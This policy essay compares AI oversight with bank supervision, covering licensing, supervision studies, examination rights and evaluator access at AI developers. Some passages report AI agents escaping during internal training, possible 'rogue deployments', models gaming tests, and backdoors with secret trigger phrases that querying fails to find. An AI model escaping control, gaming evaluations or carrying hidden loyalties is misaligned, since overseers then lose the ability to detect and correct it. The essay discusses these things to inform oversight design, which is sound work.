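Many people object that licensing would protect the leading companies. Applications cost money, and large companies have more lawyers and lobbyists. A regulator that has dealt with the same few firms for years may also come to see a newcomer mainly as a risk. Banking offers some support for this worry. American regulators approved more than a hundred new banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and a handful a year in the decade after, although low interest rates probably explain part of the fall.

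Belfield replies that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. If a training run costs $1 billion and the licence costs $20 million, the licence adds 2%, which would be unlikely to stop a company that could raise $1 billion. A start-up that trained smaller models wouldn't need a licence.

This is a good reply as long as the threshold stays at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones, as compute gets cheaper, so someone would have to keep raising it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, but existing licence holders would have an incentive to lobby against each increase.

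His reply also doesn't deal with favouritism, since a regulator could refuse a newcomer for bad reasons. To limit the influence of incumbents, Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can move between the regulator and the industry, panels with outside members, and enough technical staff that the regulator needn't rely on the companies' expertise. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would also help, because a newcomer could then challenge an unexplained refusal in court. But the newcomer couldn't train its model during the case, and its licensed competitors could keep improving theirs.

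## How well has bank supervision worked?

It is hard to measure how much good bank supervisors do. They spend most of their time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison might show that closely supervised banks fail more often, even if supervision makes failure less likely. The best studies use cases where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' health.

### When the supervisors left

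In September 1983 a US regulator of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, officially for better transport links. Most of the supervisory staff resigned rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018; final version 2021) reports that only two field supervisors stayed, with almost 500 associations to oversee in five states. Later in the decade, three associations per supervisor was considered normal. A separate group of examiners, who checked the accounts but couldn't demand changes, kept more of its staff but carried out far fewer examinations.

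Supervision took about two years to recover. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's federally chartered associations, about 170 of them, with associations elsewhere under the same rules. By the end of 1985, the loss of supervision had raised the share of assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. A typical association with $100 million in assets had only about $3.5 million of capital, so losing half of the extra $7 million in risky investments would have wiped out its capital. The district's associations also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger. The increase in risky investments stopped once other districts sent 250 staff to inspect the associations for six weeks in early 1986.

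The oil and property boom in Texas at the time doesn't seem to explain these results. They were nearly identical without the Texan associations, and similar commercial banks in the district, under a different supervisor, didn't take the same risks. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. These figures are rougher than the other results because they rely on how often similar risks led to failure in other districts.

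This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but it comes from a case where supervision almost disappeared. The associations also had very little capital and had just gained permission to make new kinds of loans. The study doesn't show whether a bank with 40 supervisors would be safer with 50.

### More hours for similar banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) comes closer to answering that question. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts whose boundaries date from 1913, so a medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district but not in another. In 2014 the largest banking group in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on the top few banks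 in each district as those banks' size, complexity and condition would predict.

The researchers matched each of these banks with two similar banks that were in other districts but not among the largest there, and compared the groups from 1991 to 2014. At the closely supervised banks, the share of loans in trouble was 0.48 percentage points lower, or about a quarter. Profits were also steadier, and the difference in risk was largest in downturns. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, so supervisors don't seem to have made them safer just by discouraging lending.

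The study has data on how many hours supervisors worked but not on what they did, so it can't show which part of their work helped. It also can't fully rule out that a region's leading banks have some other advantage, such as more loyal customers. Failures were too rare to study, and the study leaves out the very largest banks because no other district had a suitable match. That omission matters for AI because a frontier developer probably has more in common with JPMorgan Chase than with a regional bank.

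### Strict and lenient examiners

Banks chartered by a US state often have two supervisors, one state and one federal, that take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012; final version 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners at the same bank. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. Banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

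The comparison shows that examiners differ, but not which of them gave the right rating. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same timetable to study how strict supervision affected banks during the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early in the crisis, and supervisors were then too busy to change course. Strict supervision raised these banks' chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, when the average was 3.4%.

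The stricter supervisors seem mostly to have closed banks that more lenient ones would have allowed to carry on with hidden losses. They made banks admit losses and cut dividends, and they closed failing banks about a year sooner, at a lower cost to the insurance fund. Their banks also lent less, even in categories where few borrowers defaulted. But Granja and Leuz (2022), as summarised by Correia and colleagues, found that lending rose after a federal supervisor of savings banks was abolished, because stricter supervision then led the banks to correct poor management.

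Supervisors are also fairly good at recognising a bank that is about to fail. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors' ratings strongly predicted failure within a year. More than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had already faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of the banks that survived. But a warning a year ahead may come too late to save a bank, and it helps only if someone acts on it.

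### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and it quadrupled in size in a few years. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who led the Fed's work on bank supervision, says SVB's weaknesses were unusually obvious. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45% across the industry, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The rules let it leave those losses out of its capital until it sold the bonds. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

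In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had failed that March. According to the review, supervisors issued six findings in November 2021 about how SVB managed its liquidity, including its stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. In May 2022 they issued three more, about weak oversight by the board, poor risk management and the internal auditors. That summer they lowered the bank's rating for management. They didn't issue a finding on interest rate risk until November 2022, after most of that year's rate rises. They had also started to prepare a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement to fix problems, but hadn't finished it when the bank failed. SVB had 31 open findings by then, about three times the average for similar banks.

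So the supervisors recorded many problems but forced the bank to fix few of them, and they missed some of the most important ones. Tarullo concludes from the published documents that the supervisors concentrated on SVB's procedures for managing liquidity and paid little attention to whether it had enough cash. The Fed's inspector general found that they were reassured by the bonds' high credit quality and apparently didn't realise how far the bonds' market price had fallen. When SVB's own models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions, and even then the supervisors didn't respond quickly or firmly.

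On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed it the day after that.

It isn't clear who was responsible for the delays. The Fed's review attributed them partly to an earlier policy change, after which staff felt they needed more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, wanted tougher regulation, so critics had some reason to doubt this explanation. Tarullo thinks the record doesn't show how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from senior officials who reviewed their recommendations slowly or demanded too much proof.

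### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, intervened at Credit Suisse far more forcefully than the Fed did at SVB. According to its own December 2023 report on the crisis, FINMA conducted 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. It identified 382 points that required action and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. From 2012 on, it also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and filed 16 criminal complaints.

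Credit Suisse's scandals continued in 2021, when it lost about $5.5 billion in the collapse of Archegos, an investment firm, and had to freeze $10 billion of funds linked to Greensill, a failing finance company. Customers withdrew huge sums in October 2022 after rumours about the bank's health. It still met its capital requirements in March 2023, when the Swiss authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

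FINMA argues that it had reached the limits of its powers. It can't fine a bank, and Switzerland had no rules making named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. FINMA asked for both, and for more freedom to publish its enforcement cases. But it has an obvious reason to blame the law for its own failure. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry held Credit Suisse's managers mainly responsible, but also criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017, which made it look stronger than it was.

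The power to fine Credit Suisse might have helped FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, but American supervisors had that power over SVB and didn't use it. FINMA could issue reprimands, which Credit Suisse could withstand, or close the bank, which nobody wanted. It had too few measures in between that would really hurt, such as the Federal Reserve's asset cap on Wells Fargo.

### Is supervision fit for purpose?

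Tarullo argues that supervision usually works fairly well but will keep failing badly from time to time, even under leaders who want it to be tough. He warns against judging it only by the banks that failed, because nobody publishes reports on the banks that supervisors quietly saved. But three of the 30 largest US banks failed within two months in 2023, and the Fed's criticisms of its own work afterwards closely resembled those it had made after the 2008 crisis.

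He first asks why banks need supervisors when they already have thousands of pages of rules. A regulator can measure a factory's pollution but can't directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so it sets requirements for things it can measure, such as capital. Banks can then meet the requirements and take more risk anyway. Early international rules, for example, required no capital for promises to lend that lasted up to a year, so banks made many that lasted just under a year. Supervisors inside the bank can spot this and push back.

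Tarullo argues that supervisors have a career incentive to follow a checklist rather than look for new problems. Senior officials can't follow everything their staff do, so they issue priorities, which become the checklist. An examiner who works through it has a defence if the bank later fails, while one who spends three months on an unlisted worry may annoy a boss now to prevent a failure that probably won't happen for years, if at all. Supervisors he has asked over the years gave much the same account. Leaders who add priorities to toughen supervision can therefore leave examiners less time to look for anything new.

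Outside pressure mostly works against tough supervision. A bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh will complain to the examiners' bosses or to Congress, but the public can't see when examiners are lenient because supervision is secret.

The banking industry and the current leaders of the US agencies complain instead that examiners burden banks with matters of process. SVB is quite good evidence for this, since its supervisors wrote findings about its liquidity procedures while its actual position got worse. Tarullo partly agrees, saying that examiners with a checklist may write up trivial problems to show that they are working, or insist on a standard procedure when the bank's own works just as well.

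But he calls the agencies' remedy of concentrating on material financial risks badly misguided. SVB's failure also supports his view. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed, a process failing, while its reported capital was well above the minimum. An examiner who had to show probable financial harm before issuing a finding might have waited until depositors could see the harm too.

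More or fewer findings would have done little for a bank that already had 31 open, but a deadline might have helped. After the 2023 failures, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a clearer process for escalating concerns. Tarullo thinks this could help a little, because it would show who had decided to wait. He puts more hope in an AI system that would review all the information supervisors hold and flag possible problems, with a record of what each official did about each flag. Such a system would have no career to protect, but he admits that the idea is speculative, and a supervisor could still dismiss a flag for bad reasons.

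### Capture and its remedies

*Capture* means a supervisor comes to serve the firms it oversees. Bribery is the crudest form, but the more common worry is that examiners want a job at the bank or gradually adopt its point of view. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. His interviewees described colleagues who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and one claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks.

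Politicians can also weaken supervision on the industry's behalf. In January 2006 US agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Tarullo recounts that members of Congress from both parties complained at a hearing that the guidance would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on this kind of loan.

The evidence that supervisors go easy on banks to get jobs there later is weaker than commonly believed. In the 2012 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture. In a later version, they found no support for the revolving door as an explanation and pointed instead to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. Tarullo also cites research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks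 hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement gets tougher.

*Cooling-off periods* address the job problem directly. In 2002 the lead examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for Riggs, which turned out to have hidden accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave government, from joining a bank they recently oversaw. This prevents the most blatant cases with few drawbacks. But if the research on hiring is right, a much longer ban would mostly discourage good people from becoming examiners.

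Another remedy is to rotate examiners between banks, but there is little direct evidence on whether this makes examiners tougher. The alternation between state and federal examiners offers a partial test, and Kandrac and Schlusche read the results as showing that banks put off fixing problems until the stricter examiner arrived. A new examiner can notice problems the last one missed, but a bank that expects a change can also wait for a more lenient examiner.

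Keeping supervisors physically further from banks, another way to limit capture, seems to do more harm than good. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela's *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and took greater risks than similar banks nearby. The effect was stronger where the closure made the supervisors' drive longer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). What the local offices learned by being close apparently mattered more than any capture they suffered from.

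*Cross-firm reviews* look more promising, because an examiner who has become used to one bank's habits has to defend them to colleagues who know other banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Fed built its supervision of the largest banks around committees that bring together supervisors of different banks, economists and market specialists. Tarullo likes that supervisors can raise a half-formed worry there without risking a formal rejection. But he finds the results difficult to judge, and some participants told him that the system had become rigid. The system also requires too many skilled people to work for thousands of banks, though that would be less of an obstacle for an AI overseer with only a handful of developers.

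### What carries over to AI

SVB's supervisors had sixteen months between their findings on liquidity and the bank's collapse, and that wasn't enough. An AI overseer could have much less time, since a developer may train and start using a new model within months. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to check a system and the authority to stop it, which in AI are currently held by different parties. SVB shows that giving both to one agency doesn't guarantee that the agency will use its authority.

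At SVB, supervisors could delay action without anyone having to decide to wait. A different default could make action more likely. If a developer hadn't fixed a serious security weakness by an agreed date, a restriction, such as a ban on giving more staff access to the model, could take effect automatically unless a senior official cancelled it in writing.

An AI overseer would also find it harder than bank supervisors do to learn from mistakes. When a US bank fails and costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires an inspector general to investigate what the supervisors did. Investigators can work backwards from the bank's balance sheet. Secret misuse of a model might leave no comparable record and no obvious date on which to begin an inquiry. An AI overseer would need other triggers for an outside review, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's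 systems. Reviewers could also reopen a random sample of the cases the overseer had closed.

Economists also could not repeat the Arkansas study with AI developers, because there are only a few frontier developers, all quite different from one another. The study had about 170 associations in one district and many more elsewhere for comparison. An AI overseer would have to test itself more directly, as airport security agencies do when they send staff through checkpoints with fake weapons to see whether the screeners notice. With a developer's agreement, the overseer could plant a false entry in the access logs, or have an employee use a model for a forbidden but harmless project, and see how long its examiners took to find it.

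## What would examination rights have to reach inside an AI developer?

A bank examiner can inspect a bank's records, read a sample of its loan files, question its staff and examine the work it gives to outside contractors. Each of these rights has an equivalent at an AI developer, but some would work much better there than others.

### From loan files to safety arguments

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's books is its computer logs. Training logs can show what data went into a model, which behaviour the training rewarded and how the model's test scores changed over time. Deployment logs can show what people asked the model to do, what it did and which safeguards were on. An examiner would need both long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's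 Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests AI models and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the agents in that incident did escape during internal training and tests.

A bank has to keep its accounts in a prescribed form, whereas an AI developer mostly decides what to log and when to delete it. A right to read the logs would therefore achieve little unless developers were also required to keep them. Logs of public use also contain customers' private conversations, but an examiner looking for misuse by insiders could skip most of those and concentrate on logs of internal use.

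A loan file shows what the borrower earns, what the house is worth and why the bank agreed to lend. The equivalent for a model is a set of test results and a written argument, often called a *safety case*, that the model is safe enough to use. METR (2026), the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, examined such an argument from Anthropic, which held that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

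An examiner with doubts about a loan can compare it with thousands of older ones and see how many borrowers repaid. Nobody has a comparable record for safety arguments. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the test. Two competent examiners could therefore read the same file and reach opposite conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up against deception. These levels would indicate how thorough an audit was, but not whether its conclusions were correct.

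Of the methods bank examiners use, staff interviews carry over best to AI developers. "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" is as good a question for a researcher as for a banker, and researchers often have doubts that they never put in a report. But a researcher may not be able to explain a model's behaviour as a loan officer can usually explain a loan, because the behaviour came from training, not from code that someone wrote.

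Bank supervisors can examine the contractors that do a bank's work. An AI examiner with the same right could inspect the cloud companies a developer uses, and perhaps the firms that supply its training data. If a developer owns its data centres, the examiner would have to inspect those instead.

### Levels of access to the model

An AI examiner would also need access to the model itself, which developers can grant at several levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

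| What the examiner gets | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface, as a customer has | Does the product refuse dangerous requests? | Could the model have helped if it hadn't refused? |
| The model's written reasoning as well | How did it seem to reach its answer? Did it mention being in a test? | What did it leave out of its reasoning? |
| A version without refusal training | What could the model do for a thief or an insider? | Does it have abilities or aims that ordinary questions don't bring out? |
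| The weights | Does retraining reveal hidden abilities? Does its internal activity suggest deception? | Who at the company uses the model, and for what? |

*Refusal training* teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. If an examiner asks a model how to make a virus more infectious and it refuses, the examiner learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could answer without it. Someone who steals the weights can usually train the refusals away fairly cheaply, and an insider may have a version that never had them. To find out what those people could do with the model, the examiner has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

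Access to the weights matters most when someone may have hidden something in the model. An insider could, for example, train it to favour a particular person whenever a secret phrase appears. An examiner who doesn't know the phrase could send a million queries without triggering the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This single experiment suggests that queries alone are a poor way to look for a planted loyalty. It doesn't show how much the weights would have helped without the data.

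An AI agent consists of a model's weights and the software around them, which gives the model tools and memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An examiner should therefore test the agents that the company's own staff use, with the same tools.

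### Who can alter, copy or instruct the model?

None of this access to the model would let an examiner catch a chief executive who uses it against a political opponent. The examiner would need records about people.

The records on copying would list everyone who can read the files containing the weights, and log each copy and its destination. The records on altering would show who changed the training data or the behaviour that training rewards, and who approved the change. The records on instructing would show who can run the most capable models without the usual safeguards, on how many chips, and what they asked the models to do. All these records would have to cover the chief executive's account too.

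Examination rights would have to reach the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot, as a case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which had bypassed the company's review process, but didn't name the person responsible in its statement. An examiner could have asked for the name and the record of the change.

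Executives might try to delete evidence from the developer's logs, but a fairly simple method can expose this. Each new log entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if anyone changes or removes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. If the developer sent the newest code to the overseer every hour, the overseer could later check that nobody had rewritten the log, without storing any of the company's secrets.

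Reading the log wouldn't reveal activity that nobody logged, so the examiner could compare the log with records of chip use. A small private project wouldn't stand out in the company's electricity use, but the software that assigns work to chips normally keeps a record for each chip. The examiner could look for chips that had been busy all week with no listed job. An executive might disguise the project under a dull name, so the examiner should also choose some jobs at random and ask the people named on them what they were doing.

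### What the companies have allowed so far

Developers had already let outsiders in before the promises of September 2026, but on terms that no bank examiner would accept. In February and March, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

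METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the conditions that came with this access. Any company could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR needed good relations with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but a bank examiner doesn't need the bank's permission to return.

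Amodei promised employee-like access in September, and Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI, but Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team this access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR team is about half the size of an average New York Fed team at a complex bank, but those banks had far more staff than Anthropic.

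METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. In the first report from this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but readers can't check it.

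A bank supervisor also keeps its evidence secret, but it can act on what it has read without having to persuade the public. METR can put pressure on Anthropic only by publishing, so every redaction weakens its influence.

The access has still been useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't false, but only someone who had read the private version could see how much doubt it left out.

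OpenAI's programme is much more limited. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of Apollo's staff will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert the controls on them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error, for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

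The fourth organisation, Transluce, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that exists only inside the company, but can't publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

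Conversations with staff are also restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

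OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It may well deepen them, and it let assessors in voluntarily. But as of early December 2026, it hasn't delivered what Altman promised. The limits on conversations would especially hamper an examiner investigating senior managers, because those managers could learn which employees wanted to talk.

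Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since Amodei has also asked for legislation. A public overseer would probably have similar social ties, because it would have to recruit from the same small field.

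### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't specify what the three had done.

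Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

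In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni was also involved. They write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, because nobody can tell what is allowed if normal conduct one month is grounds for dismissal the next. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

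The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and a company is entitled to protect its secrets. But the episode shows what can go wrong when employees can talk to an outside investigator only on the company's terms. The company writes the rules, decides whether someone has broken them and doesn't have to publish its evidence. Even if OpenAI was justified, a cautious employee could reasonably decide to tell METR less next time.

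Bank employees have better protection. Under section 1831j of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank may not dismiss an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. An employee who believes they were dismissed for this reason can sue, and the court can order the bank to reinstate them. The bank can still dismiss someone who leaks secrets to a competitor, but it may have to defend its reasons in court.

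A similar law for AI would need to cover conversations with any outside evaluator the overseer appoints, because evaluators such as METR aren't government agencies. It should also let employees speak to an examiner without telling their employer, and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids this. Examiners could routinely interview many employees, so that being interviewed wouldn't mark anyone as an informer.

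### Could the examiner leak the secrets?

Giving an examiner access to more information makes it a more attractive target for thieves. Hackers have already reached sensitive information at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a much larger organisation than any AI evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses.

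Limiting what each evaluator knows reduces the damage from a breach. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

The best protection against theft is to work on site, as bank examiners already do with highly sensitive papers. An AI examiner could also run tests there, on the developer's own chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their evaluators work on site. However, the developer may be able to watch, and if it sees the examiner's questions, it could train its next model to answer them well. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation, argues that evaluators and developers need protection from each other. An overseer could bring its own sealed computer, connect it only to the model and erase it under supervision before leaving. This would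 be slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for the tests that a developer would gain most from seeing.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because even an honest examiner can carry an idea out of the building without copying a file. A few words about a new training method could be worth billions to a competitor. The law already offers some protection. A federal employee who unlawfully reveals a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year, and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts reports on bank examinations. Congress could also exempt reports on AI examinations. It is harder to protect secrets when an examiner leaves to work for a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its rules for evaluators, and a public overseer would need them too. Examiners also rarely need the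 most valuable secrets. For instance, they don't need to know how a company trained a model to find out who copied it.

### Would the US Constitution allow it?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. A developer that didn't want examiners in its systems would probably rely on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to the police on demand. A hotelier who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person, such as a judge, review a demand before they faced punishment.

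The main exception is for *closely regulated industries*, on the theory that anyone who enters one can't reasonably expect to keep inspectors out. Warrantless inspections must still serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulation, and the law must limit when inspectors can come and what they can look at. In *Patel*, the majority counted only four industries that the Court had recognised: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

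AI developers almost certainly don't qualify today for the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. They face much less regulation than hotels, which the Supreme Court held didn't qualify in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). If Congress created a detailed licensing system for frontier AI, the overseer would have a better case. The danger to the public would be a much stronger argument than it was for hotels, and the industry's youth wouldn't necessarily count against the overseer. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mine inspections, the Court said it would be absurd for a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power to escape inspection simply because its regulation was recent. But the *Patel* majority wanted to keep the exception narrow, and a bank examiner's freedom to look at anything is hard to reconcile with the requirement that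 the law limit inspectors' discretion.

Congress could avoid relying on the exception by letting the overseer demand records, giving the developer a few days to object before a judge, and requiring the developer to preserve everything in the meantime. The Court suggested something similar in *Patel*, where it noted that the police could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. If the overseer needed a warrant, it wouldn't have to suspect a crime. Since the 1960s the Court has let inspectors get a warrant by showing that they chose the business under a reasonable general plan. A plan to inspect every frontier developer four times a year would probably be enough.

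Requests that a developer could challenge in court would work well for obtaining a particular set of files. They would be an awkward basis for the continuous access that matters most in bank supervision, because the developer could contest each new request. Congress could make continuous access a condition of a licence to train frontier models, so that a developer accepted it in advance. Courts might still reject a condition that went much further than safety required, such as permission to read every employee's private messages.

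The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is probably a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They are concerned with laws that stop a company from releasing a model or publishing research, but reading a company's logs doesn't stop it from speaking. Requiring a company to publish its opinions is legally riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An overseer would face less legal risk if it asked for existing records in private.

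Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on a question of great economic and political importance, so Mark and Scher think new AI powers of this kind would need a new statute. An agency that relied on an old law to examine AI developers would probably lose in court.

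## Which of these powers do governments have over AI developers today, and which are proposed?

Bank examiners have a standing right to look through a bank's files, but no law in force gives a government that right over an AI developer. The European Union has the broadest powers, but they apply only to models on its own market. The US government has kept some models from customers, using laws written for other purposes and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

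A bank supervisor can inspect at will, order changes, stop an activity and punish concealment. The table compares those four powers with the laws governments had enacted, and the other powers they were using over AI developers, by early December 2026. It includes New York's law, which doesn't take effect until January 2027. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

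| | Inspect at will | Command changes | Stop an activity | Punish concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
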